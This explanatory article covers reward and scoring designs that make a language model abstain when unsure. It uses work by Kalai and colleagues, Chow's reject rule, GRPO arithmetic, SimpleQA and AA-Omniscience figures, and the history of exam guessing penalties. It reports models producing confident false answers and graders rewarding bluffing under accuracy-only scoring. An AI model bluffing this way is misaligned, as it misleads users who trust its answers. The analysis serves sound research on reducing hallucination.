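# Designing rewards that make abstaining rational when a language model is unsure

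## Why models guess when only right answers count

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that writes text a word or part of a word at a time, having learned from an enormous body of writing which words tend to come next. When people use one to look up something it has no information about, it often gives a confident, plausible but false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. It could instead abstain, or decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Whether it does depends partly on how developers score it, both during training and in later tests. Developers can therefore encourage abstention by choosing a scoring scheme under which a model does best by answering when it is likely enough to be right and abstaining when it isn't. Some examiners deduct marks for wrong answers for much the same reason.

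The usual scheme, accuracy-only grading, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

### One question, scored

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

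The expected score is the average score over many questions of the same kind. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, then under accuracy-only grading, answering has an expected score of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and abstaining has an expected score of 0. For a model with no information about a birthday, p is about 1 in 365, the figure in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web summary of the research. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 27 points and produces some 9,973 false birthdays. A model that always abstains scores 0 and produces no false birthdays. If the guessing model can narrow each date down to ten days, it scores 1,000 points and produces 9,000 false birthdays, which don't lower its score.

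*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026; first circulated in September 2025) proves that if some response earns 1 and every abstention earns 0, the best response is never an abstention, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. The proof is a few lines long and doesn't depend on how the model works. The result also applies to a model with web search when the search finds nothing.

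On open-ended questions, guessing may score no better than abstaining. A blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question has p = 0.25, but a model that has to write out an answer may have none with a real chance of being right. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) draws this distinction in its analysis of four older benchmarks. It changes little in practice, since a model that scores the same either way still has no reason to abstain.

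Developers prefer no answer to a wrong one. As Kalai and colleagues point out, OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Accuracy-only grading gives the same score to a wrong answer and no answer. Penalizing wrong answers restores the ranking, and answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p, the model's probability of being correct, is above some threshold.

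### Two models on the same test

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single right answer. OpenAI tested two of its small models on it in 2025 without web access. They were o4-mini and its successor, GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI's tables list as gpt-5-thinking-mini. The top three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
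|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Error rate among answers | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of everything not right | 33% | 99% |

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and the error rate among answers is the share of those answers that are wrong. Both are needed because a model can get a very low error rate by answering three easy questions and skipping the rest. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark for testing where a model's knowledge runs out, reports coverage and errors among answered questions alongside accuracy for a similar reason. It also distinguishes abstaining because the model doesn't know the answer from refusing on policy grounds, such as declining to help with a weapon.

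The phrase "hallucination rate" is used for two different quantities. In the SimpleQA table of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's safety report on the model, it means wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is 75% for o4-mini. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses it for the quantity in the last row, which would be 99% for o4-mini.

In OpenAI's figures, o4-mini is two points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Because these are different models, the comparison mixes differences in knowledge with differences in how readily they guess. A rerun by Kalai and colleagues helps to separate the two. Their figures differ somewhat from OpenAI's: GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%, against 20.6%, 76.8% and 2.6% for o4-mini. They also ran GPT-5-mini with an instruction to make its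 best guess every time. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's under the same instruction, so by that measure it had looked less knowledgeable only because it guessed less. But its wrong answers rose to 76.7%, so answering another 62% or so of the questions raised its accuracy by about 6 points and its error rate by 56.

The contrast is also an extreme case. For OpenAI's larger models, the right and wrong shares in the system card leave only about 5% for abstentions by the full-size gpt-5-thinking and none for the older o3.

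### What the popular benchmarks reward

One could reply that accuracy is only one number and that nobody has to optimise for it. Kalai and colleagues checked how common it is. They took four influential leaderboards as of June 2025 and looked at how the ten benchmarks behind them treat "I don't know". Nine grade each question or sub-question as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, according to the table in their 2025 version:

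- GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, which score multiple-choice accuracy, and BIG-Bench Hard, which also has exact-match questions
- Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH, which check a final answer against the known one
- IFEval, which checks whether a text follows a list of instructions
- SWE-bench, which runs tests on a software patch
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions

WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale, is the exception, though only barely. An "I don't know" may well score 3 or 4, the range for replies that don't help the user, while a fair reply containing factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. Grading by language models can also reward bluffing, because the graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

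Ten benchmarks from four leaderboards is a small sample, and three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how people explain hallucination. Still, anyone can check the scoring rules. It is harder to show that the benchmarks affect how models behave. Kalai and colleagues argue that they do, even if no model trains on them, because developers choose data, methods and finished models with the scores in mind. This is plausible, but the researchers do not measure the effect, and GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample because OpenAI released it although it scored below its predecessor on accuracy.

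Since mid-2025, Artificial Analysis has replaced MMLU-Pro with AA-Omniscience in version 4.0 of its composite index, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, scored from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and abstaining leaves it unchanged. On the revised test of October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, which penalizes wrong answers, at 54 against 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22% of the questions, while Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59%, wrong on about 5%, and gave no full answer to the remaining third or so.

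### Where the wrong answers come from

Scoring explains why models keep guessing, but their wrong guesses originate in pretraining. In this first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word of text in which nothing is labeled true or false. It can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, tied the resulting errors to facts that appear exactly once in the training data, because the share of such facts is a good estimate of how much is missing from the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this on very simple word-pair models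 trained on film facts. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This supports the direction of the effect more than its exact size, and Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal. The theory applies to models fresh from pretraining. Later training can teach a model to abstain, and a model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors.

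The theory depends on calibration. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 are correct. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. One that knows no Māori can be perfectly calibrated about Māori by giving every answer a probability near zero, and it can then easily abstain. Deciding when to abstain is harder for a model that knows some Māori. Calibration alone also doesn't prevent false answers, since a model that is wrong every time has no calibration error if it gives each answer a probability of 0%. But calibration does let a developer set a useful threshold for answering. If the developer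 wants answers only when the probability of being correct is above 0.75, then answers the model rates at 0.75 should be correct about 75% of the time.

### How a reward becomes behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a score changes the model directly. The model generates responses to a question, a grader gives each a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that highly rewarded responses become more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected reward over the model's sampled responses, so the birthday arithmetic applies unchanged. The model does not need to understand the scoring rule or plan to exploit it, because training reinforces guesses that happen to be right and never reinforces abstentions.

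Many developers now use group-based policy gradient methods, the best known of which is GRPO. GRPO samples several responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. If a model gives two right answers, five wrong answers and one "I don't know", the average under accuracy-only grading is 0.25. The right answers score 0.75 above the average, so GRPO makes them more likely. The wrong answers and the "I don't know" all score 0.25 below it, so GRPO penalizes them equally. If all eight responses score 0, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the question. If wrong answers score −1 instead of 0, the average in the first example falls to −0.375. The "I don't know" still scores 0, which is now above the average, so GRPO makes it more likely.

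Most training set-ups can also include a KL anchor, a term that penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A stronger anchor preserves more of the starting behaviour, good or bad, and leaves the reward less able to change it.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of accuracy-only rewards on four small open models. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" where appropriate. Their algorithm, PPO, compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average, but the same logic applies. They then tested the models on 246 problems that had no answer, for instance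 because a key fact was missing. The models abstained on between 0% and 2% of them. Next, they repeated the training with a tenth of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. Three of the models then abstained on 73% to 90% of the test problems, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed. Accuracy on ordinary problems mostly fell by five percentage points or less, though it fell by up to ten on one set of 40 problems.

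This is much more direct evidence than the survey of leaderboards, since the researchers changed the reward and the behaviour changed with it. But the change applied only to unanswerable questions. On answerable ones, "I don't know" still earned 0, so a model that was unsure still did best by guessing.

### Three places to change the rule

*I-CALM* (2026), a paper on prompting models to abstain, mentions three kinds of remedy that are easy to confuse. A designer can change the score in an evaluation, the reward in training, or the rule for withholding answers once the model is in use.

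An evaluation score affects which models and methods developers keep, but it changes a model only when the benchmark is also used as training data, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* notes. A training reward changes the model directly, for every later user. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), for example, raising or lowering the reward for "I don't know" moved models along a trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

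A withholding rule filters a model's answers without changing the model. Software might get a probability for each answer and replace the answer with "I don't know" when the probability is too low, or ask the question twice and keep the answer only if the two replies agree. A hospital and a pub quiz could then use the same model with different cut-offs. The rule's usefulness depends on how well the probability, or the agreement between replies, predicts whether an answer is right. Withholding an answer that would have been right also lowers accuracy, so a developer who reports only accuracy will judge the filtered model to be worse.

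## Setting the penalty for a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct gains 1 point with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. Its expected score for answering is therefore

p − (1 − p)L.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, that is, when p > L − pL. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and dividing by 1 + L gives

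p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. A designer who starts from a threshold can find the penalty with L = t/(1 − t).

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Right answers needed to pay for one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 9 |

Kalai and colleagues use these four penalties in their experiments. The threshold rises much more slowly at higher penalties. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 moves the threshold from 0 to 0.5, while raising it from 9 to 99 moves the threshold only from 0.9 to 0.99.

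### Chow's rule

Chow (1970) worked out this rule long before language models, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. The paper dealt with pattern recognition systems, which sort inputs such as scanned characters into classes and can "reject" an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the model as assigning one penalty to an error and another to a rejection. The system should reject when the expected penalty for classifying an input exceeds the penalty for rejecting it. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.25 for a rejection, the system should reject whenever its chance of error is above 0.25, which is a confidence threshold of 0.75.

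Raising the threshold reduces errors but increases rejections. Chow's rule rejects the answers least likely to be right first, so no other rule with as many rejections makes fewer errors. As the threshold rises, however, each additional rejection removes fewer errors on average. At a threshold of 0.75, the next answers to be rejected each have about a 25% chance of being wrong, so rejecting another 100 removes about 25 errors and 75 right answers. At 0.9, rejecting another 100 removes about 10 errors and 90 right answers.

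Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. A developer with accurate probabilities could therefore estimate the error rate without marking any answers.

### Three ways to write the same rule

Instead of penalising wrong answers, a designer can give partial credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues show that a penalty of L is equivalent to a credit of t = L/(1 + L), with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a third form, in which a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and abstaining earns 0. Answering then has an expected score of exactly p − t. For a threshold of 0.75, the three forms are:

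| | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 1 | 0 | −3 | 4 |
| Abstention credit | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Third form | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 1 |

Adding 0.75 to every entry in the third form gives the abstention-credit form, and multiplying every entry by 4 instead gives the penalty form. Neither step changes which choice has the highest expected score, so the best policy is the same in all three. Kalai and colleagues used the credit form for most of their prompts because its rule is easier to follow. If abstaining earns 75%, answering is better when the chance of being right is above 75%. A small test with penalties suggested similar performance, although people can react differently to losing points than to forgoing a credit.

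Rescaling changes the size of the rewards, which matters when a developer mixes penalties in training. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, show that in the penalty form, choosing wrongly between answering and abstaining lowers the expected score by (1 + L) times the distance between p and the threshold. They divide by 1 + L to make results comparable across penalties. If p is 0.1 away from the threshold, the mistake lowers the expected score in the penalty form by 0.2 points when L is 1 and by 1 point when L is 9. In either of the other two forms, it lowers the expected score by 0.1 points under both penalties.

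A higher penalty widens the range of rewards, so a training method that only subtracts the group's average reward makes larger updates on high-penalty questions. A KL term with a fixed coefficient also has less influence when rewards are larger. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group, which cancels the difference in scale as long as every response in the group faces the same penalty.

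The choice of form can change the threshold if the model cannot tell which penalty applies. Suppose half the questions have L = 1 and half have L = 9. In the penalty form, the average penalty is 5, so the best threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83. In the other two forms, the best threshold is the average of the two separate thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9, which is 0.70. The penalty form is right if a correct answer is worth the same everywhere and only the harm from mistakes varies. The other forms assume that the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer is constant.

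### From real costs to a threshold

A designer with a particular use in mind can derive the threshold from its costs. Let a right answer be worth V to the user, a wrong one cost C and an abstention cost A, all in the same unit. Answering has an expected value of pV − (1 − p)C, and abstaining has a value of −A. Answering is better when

pV − (1 − p)C > −A,

which rearranges to p(V + C) > C − A, and so to

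p > (C − A)/(V + C).

Suppose a correct answer has value V = 1, a mistake does harm C = 4, and abstaining does harm A = 0.5. The confidence threshold for answering is then 3.5/5 = 0.70, which corresponds to a penalty of about 2.33 for a wrong answer. Ignoring the harm from abstaining would raise the threshold to 4/5 = 0.80, and the model would withhold answers that the user would be better off seeing. If abstaining does as much harm as a mistake, the threshold falls to 0 and the model should always answer.

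The harm from a mistake, C, is usually the hardest value to estimate. In this example, halving C to 2 lowers the threshold to 0.50, and doubling it to 8 raises it to 0.83. An estimate that is off by a factor of two may be good enough to choose between, say, a threshold near 0 and one near 0.7, but not to set the threshold to two decimal places.

How bad it is to abstain depends on what happens next. *Learning with Rejection*, a paper on classifiers that can abstain, gives the examples of ordering further medical tests and passing a caller to a customer representative. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) treat the abstention credit as the value of the fallback, such as a human expert or a more capable model. They stop the model partway through its reasoning if the expected reward for continuing drops below the credit.

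Suppose, with the same V and C, that the fallback is a stronger model that is right 80% of the time, and that consulting it subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Its expected value is 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 = −0.1, so A is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.78. The first model should answer when its chance of being right is above 78%, slightly below the stronger model's 80%, because consulting the stronger model lowers the reward.

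### Ten questions under three penalties

In this example, a model's probabilities of being correct on ten questions are 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. If it answers all ten, it can expect 6.5 right answers and 3.5 wrong ones. The table gives expected totals for a model that always guesses, one that knows these probabilities and follows the threshold, and one that always abstains.

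| | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 3.0 | −4.0 | −25.0 |
| Follows the threshold | 4.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Questions the threshold-follower answers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Its expected wrong answers | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

With no penalty, the threshold-follower answers every question, just as the guesser does, and both score 6.5. At L = 3 the guesser already does worse than a model that never answers. Terven and colleagues give a formula that explains why. On their scale, the average score is coverage multiplied by the difference between the share of answers that are right and the threshold. The guesser is right 65% of the time, so its average score is positive at a threshold of 0.5 and negative at 0.75.

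At L = 9, the threshold-follower gives about 3.4 fewer wrong answers than the guesser, but also about 3.7 fewer right ones. This trade is worthwhile only if wrong answers are as harmful as that penalty implies.

A model that applies the wrong confidence threshold can score much lower. If it keeps answering above 0.5 when the penalty L is 9, it scores −5.0 instead of 1.5. If it answers only above 0.9 when L is 1, it scores 2.7 instead of 4.6. A fixed threshold of 0.75 gives totals of 4.0, 3.0 and 0 for penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

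### One penalty or several

A single penalty suits a system with one use and reasonably stable stakes. It also gives each model a single score for comparison, but which model scores higher can depend on the penalty. In the October 2026 AA-Omniscience results, Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 9 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 points more incorrectly. Claude therefore scores higher if the penalty is below 9/17, or about 0.53, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 0.35. Gemini scores higher if the penalty is above that. Someone who doesn't know the exact stakes, but is sure that they justify a threshold above 0.35, can still choose Gemini on these figures.

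When stakes vary unpredictably, the penalty should equal the average harm from a wrong answer, which rare disasters can dominate. Suppose a right answer is always worth 1 and abstaining is worth 0, while a wrong answer does 1 unit of harm on nine questions out of ten and 50 on the tenth. The average harm is 5.9, so if the questions can't be told apart, the model should answer only when its confidence is above about 0.86. For nine-tenths of the questions, a threshold of 0.5 would be enough. A model using the single threshold would therefore abstain on many low-stakes questions to protect users from mistakes on a few dangerous ones.

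Using several penalties works only if the model can tell which one applies, either because the question includes it or because the context makes it clear. Kalai and colleagues favour stating the penalty and testing each model under several, since a model that does well across the range can adjust how often it abstains. They acknowledge that this makes the test less realistic, because users rarely give a confidence threshold with their questions.

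It is less certain whether training under several penalties teaches a model to adjust to them. Terven and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-14B on questions that specified a confidence threshold of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90. In one version the reward used the specified threshold, and in another it always used 0.75. They tested both versions at 0.65 and 0.85 and found no consistent gain from matching the reward to the specified threshold. This is weak evidence against the idea, because each version had only three runs of 504 questions.

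The remaining option is to set a penalty for each context without stating it, and to expect the model to judge the stakes. This is closest to ordinary use, but it is also the most work for the designer, who has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit, and that overstating the limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student. For most products, a few broad classes of stakes, each with its own penalty, would seem a sensible compromise, though choosing the classes takes judgement.

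### What developers have published

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks five outcomes (OpenAI, 2025). From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues, who cite the December 2025 version, call the ranking vague. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a further revision in August 2026, which added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

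Ranking a wrong answer below no answer, without setting a numerical penalty, rules out accuracy-only grading but leaves the confidence threshold for answering almost entirely open. Penalties of 0.01 and 99 both fit this ranking, but they put the threshold at about 0.01 and 0.99 respectively.

When a model should hedge depends on the size of the rewards as well as their ranking. Suppose abstaining earns 0, a confident answer earns 1 if right and −3 if wrong, and a hedged answer earns 0.8 if right and −1 if wrong. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the model does best by abstaining when p is below about 0.56, hedging when p is between about 0.56 and 0.91, and answering confidently above that. If a hedged answer instead earns 0.5 if right and −2 if wrong, the outcomes rank in the same order, but hedging is never the best choice.

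OpenAI asks for more caution where a wrong answer would do more harm, and its examples fit a threshold that varies with context. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean the one in New York and say so. If a user shares a blurry photo of a pill bottle, the model should ask for the name of the medication. OpenAI counts both a guess of ibuprofen and a bare refusal to answer as violations. Asking a question is a form of abstaining with little downside, so it raises the threshold for guessing in the cost formula.

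Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 as the source of the "net score", which gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. With this penalty of L = 1, a model gains on average by answering whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues consider the net score arguably better than a threshold of 0, but not suitable for every use.

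*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports results from an internal test of hard factual questions. The model was right on 60.1%, unsure on 12.9% and wrong on the remaining 27%, for a net score (right minus wrong) of about 33. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the same answers would score about −21, because only 69% of the answers it gave were right and it would need 75% to break even. The model might have answered less often if it had been told about the larger penalty.

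Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net accuracy score is slightly lower. If that score is again right answers minus wrong answers, slightly more than half of the additional answers were wrong. Scoring by accuracy alone would favour Mythos 5.1, while a penalty above 1 for each wrong answer would increase Mythos 5's lead.

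### The model still has to know p

The rule sets an incentive but, as Terven and colleagues point out, doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its own probability of being correct. In the ten-question example, the threshold-follower had the exact p for every question. Now suppose it has only its average accuracy on such questions, 65%, and assigns 0.65 to each. It is well calibrated, but at L = 1 it answers everything and scores 3.0, the same as the guesser, and at L = 3 or L = 9 it answers nothing and scores 0. An overconfident model that assigns 0.95 to each question does worse at L = 9, where it answers all ten and scores −25.

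Chow's rule, too, guarantees the best trade-off only when the system's probability estimates are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows this and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. A rough equivalent for a language model would be a stricter threshold in subjects where it tends to be overconfident. Developers can also train the model to estimate p by asking it to state a probability and rewarding it under a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability.

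Better confidence estimates can make a model's remaining answers much more accurate at the same rate of abstention. Davidov and colleagues tested Phi-3, a small open model, on olympiad mathematics problems. They trained a small add-on network to estimate, as the model reasoned, whether its final answer would be right. When the model abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were right, against 34% with the baseline methods. But it then solved only about 6% of all the problems, compared with 16% when it answered every one, so a user who could easily check each answer might prefer the model that always tries.

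## What exam penalties for guessing do to scores

Examiners had to deal with guessing long before developers of language models did. Their usual remedy is also a penalty, but its size depends on the number of options in the question, whatever harm a mistake might do. On a multiple-choice question with k options, a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1/(k − 1). A blind guess has a probability of 1/k of being correct, so its expected score is

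1/k − ((k − 1)/k) × 1/(k − 1) = 1/k − 1/k = 0.

Testing specialists call penalizing wrong answers "formula scoring" or "correction for guessing", and they call accuracy-only grading "number-right scoring". If a question has k options and a wrong answer loses L = 1/(k − 1) points, the confidence threshold for answering, L/(1 + L), equals 1/k, the accuracy of a blind guess.

| Options (k) | Penalty (L) | Threshold (t) |
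|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

These thresholds are low. On a five-option test, answering pays whenever the chance of being right is above 20%.

### Origins, and the end of the SAT penalty

When multiple-choice tests first became common, many educators thought that points from guessing were undeserved, and that scores were too high compared with tests on which students write out their answers. In *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, a teaching text for people who set exams, Frary (1988) explains how test-makers responded. They assumed that a student either knows an answer or picks at random. On four-option questions, every three wrong answers should then come with one lucky right answer, so they subtracted a point for every three wrong. If a student gets 25 right and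 12 wrong on a test with five options per question, the same assumption implies that the student guessed on 15 questions and got 3 of them right, so the score falls from 25 to 22.

Few students fit that description, and specialists knew this early on. In the 1950s, Lindquist proposed replacing the formulas with a more realistic approach based on data, in a paper that stayed unpublished for some sixty years (Lindquist and Hoover, 2015, *Some Notes on Corrections for Guessing and Related Problems*).

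The best-known test with such a penalty was the SAT, which US colleges use in admissions. It had five options per question and deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. The College Board, which runs the SAT, dropped the deduction from its Advanced Placement exams in May 2011, before dropping it from the SAT. In a notice that a California school reposted as *Changes In Advanced Placement Exams Announced*, the Board called both scoring methods valid. It said it needed more versions of each exam, and that the change made it simpler to keep them equally difficult.

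The College Board (2014) promised a "simpler, more transparent model" for the SAT from spring 2016, with no penalty for wrong answers. In its *Test Specifications for the Redesigned SAT* (2015), it added that the change would help students use their time better and remove test-taking strategies unrelated to what the test measures. A score that partly reflects skill at deciding when to guess is a less pure measure of reading or mathematics. The Board also cut the number of options to four, so keeping formula scoring would have meant raising the penalty to a third of a point.

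Loewen, in *Revising the SAT To Make It Even Worse*, objected that a score of zero had represented no knowledge under the old rule, which deducted a quarter point for each wrong answer. A student who marks "B" for every question on a 100-question, five-option test gets about 20 right and 80 wrong, for a score of 20 − 80/4 = 0. Without the penalty, the same student scores about 20. That is true of the raw score, but examiners convert raw scores to a reporting scale anyway, and they can set the bottom of that scale at a raw score of 20 as easily as at 0.

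### Forty questions, twenty known

Suppose a student takes a test of 40 questions with four options each, knows the answers to 20 and has no idea about the rest. The standard deviation in the table below measures how far luck typically moves the score from its average.

| | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, guesses the other 20 | 25 | 1.9 |
| Penalty of 1/3, guesses the other 20 | 20 | 2.6 |
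| Penalty of 1/3, leaves the other 20 blank | 20 | 0 |

Suppose a student guesses on 20 questions, with a one-in-four chance of getting each right. Without a penalty, the guesses earn an average of 20 × 0.25 = 5 points, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 1.9. Deducting 1/3 point for each wrong answer cancels the average gain but widens the gap between a right and a wrong guess from 1 point to 4/3, so the standard deviation also grows by a third. The student can avoid this variation only by leaving the questions blank.

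Frary points out that if everyone answers every question, formula scores are just number-right scores on a different scale. On this test, the formula score is 4/3 of the number right, minus 40/3. The larger standard deviation therefore doesn't make the scores any worse at ranking students. A second student who knows 24 answers is 3 points ahead of the first on average without the penalty and 4 points ahead with it, so the average gap between them also grows by a third. Under either rule, the weaker student outscores the stronger one about 9% of the time if both guess, and never does if both leave blank the questions they can't answer.

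A penalty makes the test more accurate only to the extent that students abstain, but under this penalty a student with no idea of the answer scores the same on average by guessing as by abstaining. Students who ignore the instructions and guess may even benefit. If a stronger student leaves blanks and a weaker one guesses, the weaker one finishes ahead about 4% of the time, so guessing may be worth the risk when students are competing for a few places.

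### Partial knowledge, and why "don't guess" is bad advice

*To Guess or Not to Guess* (Budescu and Bar-Hillel, 1993) showed that answering instead of leaving a blank never lowers a student's expected score, provided they pick the option they think most likely. Their probabilities for the k options add up to 1, so the most likely option must have a probability of at least 1/k, the probability at which answering and leaving a blank have the same expected score. The two choices tie only when every option looks equally likely.

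Usually they don't. Most students have partial knowledge: they can't name the answer but can rule out some options or find one more plausible than the others. If a student rules out m of the k options and picks at random from the rest, the expected gain per question is

m / ((k − 1)(k − m)).

In one of Frary's examples, a student can eliminate one option on each of 15 four-option questions. Guessing among the other three should give 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones, for a gain of 5 − 10/3, or about 1.67 points. In another, a student who can eliminate two options on each of 24 five-option questions should gain 4 points by guessing. Even a student who can't eliminate any option on a five-option question gains 0.125 points on average by choosing one they give a 30% chance of being right.

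For years, the instructions on such tests nevertheless told students not to guess if they were unsure. The psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that students who disobeyed would tend to outscore equally able students who complied. Later instructions mostly told students to guess if they could eliminate an option or had a hunch, and to leave a question blank only if they would be guessing wildly. Newspapers still wrote of a "penalty for guessing". The blog post *Creating a Lenin-style democracy* (2014) relays Mark Palko's argument against that phrase. Palko called the right strategy on the SAT "embarrassingly simple", while a *New York Times Magazine* writer had described it as a time-consuming risk analysis.

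The studies Frary lists disagree about whether students know something about the questions they leave blank. Two from 1977 found that students did better than chance when they went back to questions they had skipped or thought they knew nothing about. Angoff and Schrader, using large samples, concluded in 1984 that students would do no better than chance, but a reanalysis two years later found above-chance results in one phase of their study. This matters because Frederic Lord proved in 1975 that formula scores are the better estimate of ability if students would otherwise have guessed at random on the questions they skip under formula scoring. His theorem doesn't apply if students have partial knowledge of those questions.

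Answering is usually better than leaving a blank, but there are exceptions. A student who firmly holds a false belief may be right less often than chance, and would then score better by leaving a blank. Frary considers this no fairer than the opposite case, since it rewards a student for being timid about a mistaken belief. Some students also have aims other than a high score. The forum post *Shut Up And Guess* describes one who refused on principle to guess on a test where guessing would have raised his score, then guessed freely on another test that had no penalty. Budescu and Bar-Hillel concluded that it is very hard to write good instructions for such people, and endorsed number-right scoring because it works much the same whatever the test-taker's motives or skill at judging uncertainty. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali went further and called formula scoring irrational in *Scoring and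 Keying Multiple Choice Tests* (2004).

*An Analysis on the Corrective Formula for Multiple Choice Questions* explores raising the penalty instead, to allow for partial knowledge. If students can always exclude one option of four, the penalty has to rise from 1/3 to 1/2 of a point for guessing to gain them nothing on average. A blind guess then loses an eighth of a point on average instead of breaking even. But students differ in how many options they can exclude, so no single penalty is neutral for all of them.

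### How large should the penalty be?

If an exam is meant to make some students abstain, the best penalty depends on how students respond to it. In *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2010) simulated students who choose optimally between answering and leaving a blank. They used item response theory, which models the chance of knowing an answer as a function of the student's ability and the question's difficulty. They found that a fairly high penalty was best. It disadvantaged risk-averse students, but this effect was small compared with the measurement error that the penalty prevented. The result held for both all-or-nothing and partial knowledge, when risk aversion was related to knowledge, and when the exam had a pass mark.

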